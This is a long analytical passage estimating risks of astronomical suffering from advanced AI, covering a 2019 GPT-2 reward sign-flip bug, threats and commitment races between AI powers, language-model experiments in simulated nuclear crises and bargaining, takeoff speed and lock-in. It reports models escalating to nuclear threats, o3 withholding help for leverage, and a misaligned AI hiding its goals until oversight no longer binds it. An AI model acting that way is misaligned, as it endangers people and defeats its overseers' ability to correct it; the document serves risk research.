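A harmless version of SignFlip has already happened. In 2019, OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2 to write text that people rated highly. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the term that keeps the model's writing close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when they woke up.

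The bug led to an online discussion about whether a similar error could make a superintelligence destroy humanity or do something worse. One participant argued that people would switch the system off, as OpenAI had done, because the AI would not learn fast enough to stop them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this argument made him think such a catastrophe was about ten times less likely. He had not written down an earlier estimate, but thought he would have said about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. His new estimate was therefore about 1 in 30,000, with the same margin.

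He stopped short of a lower estimate because an important AI might learn faster than people expect, those in charge might be negligent, or the AI might never pass through a stage where it was misaligned but too weak to do harm. The other participant put the chance below one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. He wrote that it would most likely learn nothing useful, and he would have gone even lower if he didn't distrust extremely small probabilities. Kokotajlo defended his higher number by answering that such a bug had already occurred at a major AI company, and that greater care in future would reduce the probability only by another factor of ten or so.

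Suppose there had been a thousand comparable training runs (an invented number), with one such bug among them. The formula that Freitas-Groff used for rare disasters would then give 1.5/1,001, or about 0.15% per run. The bug is evidence only about how often such bugs occur. A catastrophe also requires that the AI learns the reversed goal well, that nobody notices in time, and that the AI becomes powerful enough to act on it. If only one future run matters, an overall chance of 1 in 30,000 implies about a 2% chance for all these later steps together, while one in a million implies about 0.07%. The two men could therefore agree on the chance of such a bug and still give overall estimates that differ by a factor of thirty.

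The estimate of one in a million applies less well to today's systems because it assumes an AI that starts with no knowledge. GPT-2 had already learned to write before OpenAI trained it on ratings, and companies still build language models in this order. Wang and colleagues later did something similar to the bug on purpose by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned but remained mostly coherent. A reversed reward can therefore produce a capable model that behaves badly, as well as a useless one. This supports Kokotajlo on one of the later steps, but it doesn't show whether people would notice in time.

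Kokotajlo's margin of error also raises his estimate. If he considers every order of magnitude between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 3,000 equally plausible, the average probability is about 1 in 14,000. He should use that average for a bet, and it is about twice the figure in the middle of his range.

Even so, sign errors add almost nothing to P, because 1 in 14,000 is only 0.007%. They could matter much more for the expected amount of suffering. Tomasik guesses that the future will, on average, contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. SignFlip would create the maximum, so even a 1 in 30,000 chance of it would add about thirty times as much expected suffering as Tomasik's guess. Whether anyone should act on such small probabilities is a separate question.

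Ordinary precautions against sign errors include error-correcting memory, which can deal with a stray cosmic ray, and having independent teams specify the same goal and compare the results. Tomasik also recommends research on *separation from hyperexistential risk*, where "hyperexistential" refers to outcomes worse than extinction. This principle means designing an AI so that no small error can make it create the worst possible future. For example, designers might give the AI a stronger aversion to some harmless object, such as a pattern of meaningless symbols, than to suffering. If the sign flipped, the AI would then work on producing those symbols instead of torturing anyone. Designers could also give early systems limited tasks and no full description of human values. An aversion to meaningless symbols would not help with MisconfiguredMinds, where the sign is correct but the AI has the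 wrong idea of happiness.

### The values of d

The worked example uses the following values, all of them invented to show how the calculation behaves.

| Outcome | How the value could arise | d |
|---|---|---|
| A: accountable institutions | 1% × 10% | 0.001 |
| B: a small human group | 30% × 10% | 0.03 |
| C: one misaligned AI | 4% × 10% + 1% × 10% | 0.005 |
| D: several rival powers | 25% × 4% | 0.01 |

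In A, there is a 1% chance that institutions adopt extreme punishment for digital minds or build an AI that is a near miss in alignment and, if they do, a 10% chance that they fail to correct this before it causes astronomical suffering. A policy of endless torture would have to survive elections, courts and changes of opinion, although voters can be vengeful too.

Outcome B has the highest estimate because one person's character can determine what happens. The 30% is the chance that the ruler has cruel or vengeful aims, and it is well below the two thirds in Althaus and Baumann's list. The 10% is the chance that such a ruler pursues those aims far beyond any real group of enemies, in a way that becomes very hard to avert within ten years. A reader who thinks that power mostly attracts such people, and that they would never be satisfied, could reasonably multiply the result by five.

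In C, the 4% comes from multiplying a 20% chance that training leaves the AI with a spiteful tendency by a 20% chance that this becomes a lasting goal. The example assumes that only a tenth of such AIs cause astronomical suffering, because a vengeful AI with no rivals left may have nobody to punish. The second product, for near misses, is a 1% chance that the AI cares about minds but misunderstands what is good for them, times a 10% chance that the minds it creates are miserable rather than just odd.

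In D, there are several rulers or AI systems, so the chance that at least one has such aims is fairly high even if some of the powers are democracies. But rivals can object, offer something in exchange for restraint or threaten to intervene, and a power that wastes resources on cruelty may fall behind. The chance that the suffering becomes astronomical is therefore only 4%, compared with 10% in B. The estimate is still as high as 4% because a small share of an astronomical amount of computing is enough to pass the threshold, and the other powers may not think that saving a rival's victims is worth a war.

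## Conflict between AI systems

Threats between rival powers could cause astronomical suffering even if none of the rivals is cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. An altruist is a tempting target because, unlike a paperclip maximizer, she would give up a lot to prevent torture.

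But carrying out such a threat is wasteful for both sides. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center, compares it to going to war. The threatener uses resources to do harm and risks retaliation, and both sides could have done better by making a deal. An estimate of k, the probability of the event through conflict, therefore depends on why capable agents would fail to make a deal.

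### Why rational agents fight

Clifton starts from three explanations for war by the political scientist James Fearon: the two sides may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, may have private information, or may be unable to commit to a settlement.

Indivisible stakes alone are rarely a good reason to fight. Suppose, with invented figures, that two powers, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100 units to each of them. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 units from the damage, so fighting leaves A with 40 units and B with 20 on average. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 units is better for both than war. If they can't divide the territory, they can draw lots for it with a 60% chance for A, which gives them 60 and 40 on average, without the damage. Clifton describes a version of this idea from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which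 both sides trust a simulator of the war and accept its result.

Private information is harder to deal with. If each side has secret weapons, A may put its chance of winning at 80% while B puts its own at 70%. A then expects 60 units from a war and B expects 50, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. They could tell each other about their weapons, but a secret weapon may be useless once the enemy knows about it. Each side would also gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

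A comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda explains how an inability to commit can cause war even when both sides know everything and can divide the stakes. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise from 60% to 95%. B would get 20 units on average by fighting today. Once A is stronger, B would get −15 on average by fighting, so it would have to accept whatever A offered, even nothing. A may promise to leave B 30 units forever, but nobody can make A keep that promise. B may therefore attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Rivals whose AI systems improve at different speeds could face shifts like this repeatedly.

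### Commitment races

An AI that could bind itself to keep its promises would avoid that kind of war, but it could also bind itself to carry out threats. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. In Clifton's version, a crash costs each driver 10 points, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 while the other gains 1, and nobody gains or loses if both swerve. If each driver chooses at random, with odds that make swerving and driving on equally good for the other, each drives on one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred.

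Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents that care about consequences want to commit as early as possible, even though committing too early can be disastrous. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window will win, because the other driver then does better by swerving. Both drivers therefore want to throw out the wheel first, and if they do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash. An agent that commits early knows little about the other side, but one that waits to learn more may find that its rival has already committed.

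People have only weak ways to bind themselves to a threat. Clifton mentions, for example, that someone who makes a threat can't normally arrange to be legally imprisoned for failing to carry it out. But an AI might be able to rewrite its own code, or build a successor, so that it could no longer back down.

Clifton expects greater transparency to help in some cases and hurt in others. A country that watches its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device and be able to intervene. But transparency can also encourage dangerous commitments. In a game of chicken, a driver has little reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver can't see him do it.

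### A threat game with numbers

Suppose power T demands 20 of the 100 units of resources that its rival R owns, and threatens to create a vast number of suffering minds if R refuses. R cares about suffering and would consider their creation as bad as losing all 100 units. T would use up 10 units of its own resources carrying out the threat. All the figures in this game are invented.

R doesn't know whether T has committed itself to carrying out the threat or is bluffing. If R yields, it loses 20 units. If it refuses, its expected loss is 100 units multiplied by the chance that the threat is real. R should therefore refuse if it puts the chance of a bluff above 80%, and yield if it puts it lower.

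Now suppose that exactly 80 of every 100 such threats are bluffs, so that R loses as much on average by yielding as by refusing. If R always yielded, bluffing would be free and more powers would try it, so R has to refuse some of the time. A bluffer gains 20 units when R yields and, let us say, loses 20 units' worth of reputation when R refuses. Bluffing then stops being profitable once R refuses half of all threats. R can't tell which threats are real, so it also refuses half of the real ones:

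P(execution) = P(threat is real) × P(R refuses) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Ten threats in a hundred are carried out, and each time the two sides together lose 110 units in a dispute over 20. R would have given in if it had known that the threat was real. T may still find real threats worthwhile, because each one gains it 20 units half the time and loses it 10 the other half, for an average gain of 5.

Better verification reduces the share of threats that are carried out. If inspectors can establish in 80% of cases whether T has really bound itself, R will yield to the real threats in those cases and ignore the bluffs. Only the other 20% of cases can end with T carrying out its threat, so with the same mix of real threats and bluffs, T carries out two threats in a hundred instead of ten. But T now gains an average of 17 units from a real threat instead of 5, which makes threats more attractive. If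 threats became five times as common, T would carry out as many as before.

Now suppose T commits more cautiously, so that its commitments become binding only after a delay, and that during the delay it withdraws three quarters of the real threats that R is going to refuse. The chance that refusing leads to execution is then 5%, far below R's limit of 20%, so R refuses every threat. Executions fall to five per hundred threats, and since nobody gives in any more, powers have little reason to make threats. However, a power that accepts the delay loses bargaining strength, so it will probably want its rivals to accept the same rule.

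### Splitting k into factors

For the worked example, it helps to divide k into four factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

k = t × f × e × h

Here t is the chance that at least one power makes a serious threat against a rival, f is the chance that such a threat fails to deter, e is the chance that the threatener then carries one out, and h is the chance that the harm is suffering above the threshold and becomes very hard to avert within the ten-year window. Experiments with language models provide some evidence about t and f and a little about e. There is no experimental evidence about h, because none of these experiments uses suffering as the threatened harm.

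### Language models in simulated crises

In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that all five models tested escalated to some degree, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. In rare cases, the resulting arms races ended in nuclear war.

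In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

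At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and after only 18% of those that used nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Taken literally, these results would put t near 100% and f at about 75%, although an opponent that doesn't de-escalate isn't necessarily refusing a particular demand.

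The models rarely carried out the most extreme threats. They escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack in 29% to 64% of their games, depending on the model, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. This suggests that e may depend on errors as well as deliberate decisions.

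Payne also found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference. Still, a model's peaceful behaviour in one test may not carry over to another.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. GLM-4.7, the model with the highest total, threatened nuclear force in 22% of its answers. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. This makes it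 difficult to say that the models have a stable tendency to threaten or to hold back.

These rates are much lower than in Payne's games, but the tests were very different. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single multiple-choice recommendation, while Payne's models played against an opponent over many turns and could lose. A model playing to win has little reason to concede, whereas a real country may still have a lot to protect after conceding.

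### Bargaining and social dilemmas

Other experiments test whether models can reach or keep a bargain. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), four models played a game in which each player repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. A player did best by attacking a passive opponent, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. The game ended at the first attack. Each condition had 80 games, 20 for each model.

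| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players told that the game had ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |

Messages reduced the number of wars even though players could break their promises, which is mildly encouraging for bargaining. The increase with a third player may simply reflect having one more player who might attack. If each player attacked independently, a 65% chance of war with two players would imply about 79% with three. Chupilkin warns against applying the results to real states. The rules also made restraint unusually risky, since a player who was attacked could not retaliate later.

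AI models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperation rates in that game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An average across models would therefore be little help in predicting a future with two or three particular AI systems.

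Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be better for one party without being worse for any other, so it includes overfishing as well as war. They describe a test called GovSim, in which groups of models shared fishing grounds, pastures or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more capable models will cooperate better. It examined 8,807 private thoughts that models wrote while working on tasks where helping another agent had no downside for the helper. OpenAI's o3 often withheld help deliberately, and its thoughts contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". GPT-4.1-mini seldom withheld help on purpose but did badly because it was less competent. Such thoughts may be after-the-fact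 justifications rather than causes of a model's choices.

Private information doesn't seem to stop models from agreeing, at least in ordinary business. According to *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Liang and Xu found that models negotiating a supply contract with private information about demand agreed in most cases, though later than theory predicts. The paper's own experiment tested hold-up, in which one party invests and the other then demands better terms, and found that a contract option the parties could renegotiate didn't solve the problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let models write their own contracts and found that they did badly when the parties' positions were unequal, as would be common among rival powers.

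These results apply only weakly to superintelligence. The models' only information about the situation came from a prompt, nothing real was at stake, and their training data on crises was human writing, much of it about the Cold War. They also couldn't inspect each other's code or change their own, the abilities that matter most in the theory. The experiments are better evidence about the period before superintelligence, when leaders may ask systems like these for advice. They cast doubt on the assumption that AI systems avoid threats by default, but don't provide reliable values for t, f or e in outcome D.

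### The case for a low k

The main argument for a low k is that superintelligent agents would see how wasteful conflict is and be far better able to avoid it. They might prove to each other what their code will do, which would deal with both private information and broken promises. They might also merge by jointly building a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. Hammond and colleagues mention that even less advanced systems could search for solutions people have missed, monitor agreements or mediate disputes.

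Hammond and colleagues reply that more capable agents may solve today's problems but face harder ones, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own. Verification may also be less complete than the argument assumes, because a power could show its rival one program and secretly run another. Clifton notes that the losses from a failed bargain may also grow with the power of those involved.

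*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues for a low k more directly. Its author originally thought that an agent could resist pressure from a rival's early commitments by making its own before simulating the rival. In April 2025, he reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. He still thinks his solution could prevent a disaster when two commitments conflict only slightly. In an invented example, each side has committed to demanding 52% of a resource.

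Early AI systems may make bad commitments before they are wise enough to avoid them, and people may build in such commitments even earlier. A superintelligence that later understood the mistake might be unable to undo it. A short multipolar period might leave little time for threats, but power would also shift quickly, and a declining side has the most reason to attack when that happens.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

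Some researchers try to reduce the harm done when threats fail. Clifton lists *surrogate goals*, a proposal by Baumann, as a way to deflect threats. An AI that cares about preventing suffering would also come to care just as strongly about preventing something harmless, such as the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. A rival could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening torture. If the threat failed and the rival carried it out, it would make a harmless sphere rather than cause suffering.

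A surrogate goal lowers h and leaves t, f and e unchanged. If surrogate goals redirected 80% (an invented figure) of the threats that would otherwise lead to suffering, k would fall to a fifth of its value. But the rival has to believe that the AI really cares about the sphere, and has to find threatening the sphere at least as attractive as threatening torture. The AI also has to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it yielded more readily to threats about spheres, it would attract more of them, and if it yielded less readily, the rival would go back to threatening torture.

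Surrogate goals are closely related to *safe Pareto improvements*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if the parties can be confident of this without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. The players first bind themselves to let choices made on paper determine what they do in the real game and how much they pay each other afterwards. They then choose between "dare" and "swerve" on paper.

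| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the incentives the same, so the players should choose "dare" or "swerve" as they would have before. Neither player loses from the agreement, whatever they choose, and they don't have to settle who would have won. When both choose "dare", they draw lots between a real crash and both swerving. They need a crash only five times in twelve to get an average of −2.

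The agreement is possible here because the second player has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. Conceding would normally never make sense, but here the first player then pays part of the 8 points to the second. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, and found that letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable.

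*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a version of safe Pareto improvements for agents that act through computer programs. If their default choices would clash, the programs switch to a result that is better for both agents. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

Rivals would still need credible commitments, which they may lack. There is also usually more than one safe improvement, and each side may prefer a different one, so they would have to bargain over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this bargaining harder, because players can use them to shift the gains from one side to the other. If the sides failed to agree, neither would be worse off than before, as long as they didn't start threatening each other over the choice.

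### The values of k

The worked example uses k = 0.03 in outcome D, with 0.003 and 0.15 as alternatives. All values in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Case | t: threat made | f: fails to deter | e: carried out | h: suffering above the threshold | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

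In the middle case, t is well above one half because several rivals would have many chances to make a threat over ten years. The value of f is lower than in Payne's simulation, since superintelligent powers should be better than today's models at recognising a real threat and finding a compromise. In the threat game, only one in five refused threats was carried out. At that rate, three refusals would give about a 49% chance that at least one threat is carried out, so e is 0.5.

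The value of h is a guess that depends on who is threatened as well as who makes the threat. Most threats would probably be against data centres, energy supplies or territory, and threatening to cause suffering is useful only against a power that cares about it. Even then, the threatener would have to commit to causing an enormous amount of suffering, because a brief demonstration of cruelty would fall far short of the threshold for astronomical suffering. Readers who expect surrogate goals to work, or who think few powers will care about digital minds, have reason to choose a lower h.

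In the low case, powers can mostly verify each other's commitments and settle their disputes. In the high case, several powers bind themselves early in a commitment race, and at least one of their rivals cares deeply about suffering.

In outcomes A, B and C, the example sets k at 0 because the institutions, group or AI in power have no comparable rival. They could still threaten weaker people or systems, but could usually take what they wanted without doing so. Zero is slightly too low, because powers might carry out threats with lasting effects during takeoff, before one of them wins.

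## How takeoff speed changes the outlook before and after superintelligence

The length of takeoff affects how much time rivals have to threaten each other, and probably whether any rivals are left when it ends. Takeoff length is harder to forecast than the arrival date of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the AI Futures Project's model, doesn't put much trust in its forecasts of dates, and puts even less in its forecasts of takeoff speed.

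### Where takeoff starts and ends

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, an AI's lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional in virtually all cognitive tasks.

Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on where you start measuring. Suppose, with invented dates, that the automated coder arrives in January 2028, an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything in March 2030, and superintelligence in September 2030. Takeoff lasts more than two and a half years if it starts with the coder, but only six months if it starts with the expert-level AI, which is closer to what most people mean by "human-level".

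In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Eli Lifland, whose settings produced those figures, put his own estimates at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. In August 2026, the project began simulating the training runs that companies need before they can benefit from better software, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasts. The project now assumes that everyone moves as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or treaty that slowed development would make takeoff longer than forecast.

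### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A takeoff of a few months usually requires a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. The main obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find.

The AI Futures Project's model focuses on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. With a hypothetical first doubling of six months, ten doublings would take 13 years if each took 20% longer than the last, but about 19 months if each took 30% less time. Growth in computing power would shorten both periods.

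Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

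The best available evidence suggests a gain smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Even if they were right, that is only 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as fast.

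At 9%, the product is about 0.6. In this model, each outside push to progress then produces a second push 0.6 times as large, a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. AI could therefore speed up progress considerably while the loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

The 9% could be too high, because engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. It could also be too low, because it is an average over more than a year and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team describe their calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

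In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, modelled a software-driven intelligence explosion. They relied mainly on trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance, whereas the AI Futures Project relies on research taste. According to Cunningham and colleagues, another Forethought study found that past software progress would not have sustained an acceleration without additional feedback, such as AI doing some of the research.

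Much of the remaining dispute is about bottlenecks. An AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for experiments, which need computing power. AI may also improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at diplomacy or running a state. However, a richer economy can pay for more research, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In its simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI automates all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

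The results also depend heavily on modelling choices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing, which counts better software as extra hardware, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%, but they answered before most of the evidence described here existed. Takeoffs of a few months and of several years both remain plausible, and the worked example treats them as separate cases.

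### How speed affects who holds power

A short lead matters much more in a fast takeoff. In August, the AI Futures Project cited an estimate that China's best models were about seven months behind America's. A seven-month lead makes the leader 1.5 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. If takeoff lasts less than seven months, the leader reaches superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins.

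The source of the acceleration matters too. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a software-driven explosion to concentrate power in a single country or company, since it can happen inside existing data centres. They expect an explosion that also depends on better chips and more factories to spread power more widely, because it would involve many industries and countries.

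A fast takeoff also leaves less time to notice mistakes. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo argues that developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks a few months would not be enough. A capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to, so even a careful company could miss the problem. A fast takeoff therefore makes outcome C, one misaligned AI in power, more likely.

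A fast takeoff also gives institutions less time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge in power, which they could use to capture the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. Courts and legislatures may be unable to respond to a takeover that takes five weeks, though they can respond to one that takes five years.

A fast takeoff doesn't guarantee that one power wins. The leader's AI might be superhuman at programming but not at war. Rivals could steal it, or threaten to attack while they still can, and a nuclear power could retaliate unless the leader disarmed it first. The leaders may also be very close together. In the scenario *AI 2027*, one American company is well ahead of the others, but in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he now thinks a close race is more likely because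 no company has most of the computing power.

In a slow takeoff, followers have time to copy the leader, hire its staff and build their own data centres. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, relies on this. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to hold AI at about the level of top human experts for several years and to make their research public, so that companies in many countries catch up. The proposal gives something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it is carried out.

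A slow takeoff can still end with one dominant power. Lifland points out that a government might choose a favourite among companies with similar technology, and that the favourite could then probably crush the others. Compound growth can have the same effect. If two blocs start level and one grows by 100% a year while the other grows by 60% (both figures are invented), the first is more than nine times as large after a decade. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think an explosion driven by chips and factories might begin gradually and become very fast later.

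A pause carries a similar danger. Computing power would continue to accumulate, and Kokotajlo estimates that if an agreement collapsed, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much. *Plan A* therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the agreement if the deal breaks down. The accumulated computing power also makes Kokotajlo doubt that late takeoffs would be slow, although his group's model generally links early arrival with a fast takeoff.

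Several powers could coexist long after superintelligence if none could destroy another without suffering unacceptable damage. Even a weaker power would be safe if it could do enough harm to deter an attack, as countries with small nuclear arsenals can now. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would make such deterrence easier or stop it from working. If it stopped working, even a balance that had lasted for years could end quickly.

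### What can go wrong before superintelligence

Before superintelligence, the world's computers could not run enough minds for their suffering to pass the threshold for astronomical suffering, so the danger in this period is that people settle on a course that leads to it later.

Even AI well short of superintelligence could make a small group's rule very hard to end if it watched the population, commanded weapons and ran the civil service. Kokotajlo contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which do little to help a president become a dictator at home. A rebellion would be hardest once AI had replaced the soldiers and officials, which could happen years before anyone built superintelligence.

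Laws that ignore digital minds could also become entrenched in this period. Companies might use millions of such minds before anyone has a reliable test for suffering, and the law would probably treat them as property. Investors, workers and consumers would then have something to lose from reform. Developers could write the prevailing view of digital minds into the rules they train their models to follow. If those models helped design their successors, a convenient assumption from the 2020s could end up guiding a superintelligence.

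More time would help only if people used it to look into the question. Opponents of slavery needed decades to change the law, and a takeoff of a few months would be too short for such a movement. But factory farming has grown throughout a long public debate about animal welfare. Kokotajlo also expects the speed of human thinking to limit the pace of social change. If digital minds think a hundred times as fast as people, a ten-year debate about their rights would last a thousand years for them.

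An arms race could do lasting damage without a war. Lifland expects a close contest to make racing worse, because American companies would distrust one another as well as China. Competitors might skip safety tests, or give AI systems control over retaliation to deter a surprise attack. A commitment to retaliate that seemed useful in 2028 might still bind a much more powerful system in 2035. A slow takeoff gives governments more time both to negotiate limits and to build such systems.

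### What can go wrong afterwards

Superintelligence could make it possible to settle space within the ten-year window, and early decisions about settlement may be hard to reverse. Suppose a ship leaves at 90% of the speed of light with instructions to build computers around another star. If its owners change their minds after a year, a radio message will take another nine years to reach it, and a second ship travelling at the same speed will never catch up. The owners can correct their mistake only if the AI on board still obeys them.

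Rival powers might avoid war by dividing up the stars and promising not to interfere in each other's territory. Such a treaty could prevent conflicts that lead to threats being carried out, but it would also protect any power that tortured or exploited digital minds. On the earlier figures, if one mind in a million were miserable, a thousand stars would pass the threshold in about 50 years. A thousand stars is roughly a hundred-millionth of the galaxy, so a treaty could give nearly all of it to humane powers and still allow astronomical suffering.

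Negotiators could include a ban on torture in the same treaty. This would probably be easier while everyone still lived around one star and could inspect everyone else's computers. The first few years after superintelligence might therefore be the best time to prevent such suffering, and also when a bad agreement could do the most harm.

### How a society could become permanent

A treaty or constitution matters over such periods only if it lasts. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligence could make institutions far more stable than any in history. It divides the problem into preserving information about a set of values, carrying out the intentions behind those values, and preventing disruption.

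Computers can preserve information by storing many copies and correcting any that differ. A written doctrine also needs an interpreter, because its authors can't foresee every case. An institution could store copies of AI systems that understood the original intentions, and compare new decisions with what those copies would decide. If a later version began to drift, a stored copy could replace it.

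The institution would then have to survive what brought down earlier regimes. Finnveden and colleagues consider foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favour new values. AI could replace an ageing ruler with a system that doesn't die, and loyal machines could replace subjects who might rebel. A government that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and it could forbid inventions that threatened its position. Their summary, *AGI and lock-in*, claims that such institutions could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

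This is a claim about what would be technically feasible, and it applies to good values as well as bad ones. An accountable society could use the same methods to make a ban on torture permanent. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions of the term. Riedel's requires a single AI power with stable values, so it would exclude a world with several rival powers. A broader definition requires only that some property of the world will very probably last a very long time. Under that definition, rivals who agree on nothing else could still lock in a world where digital minds have no rights.

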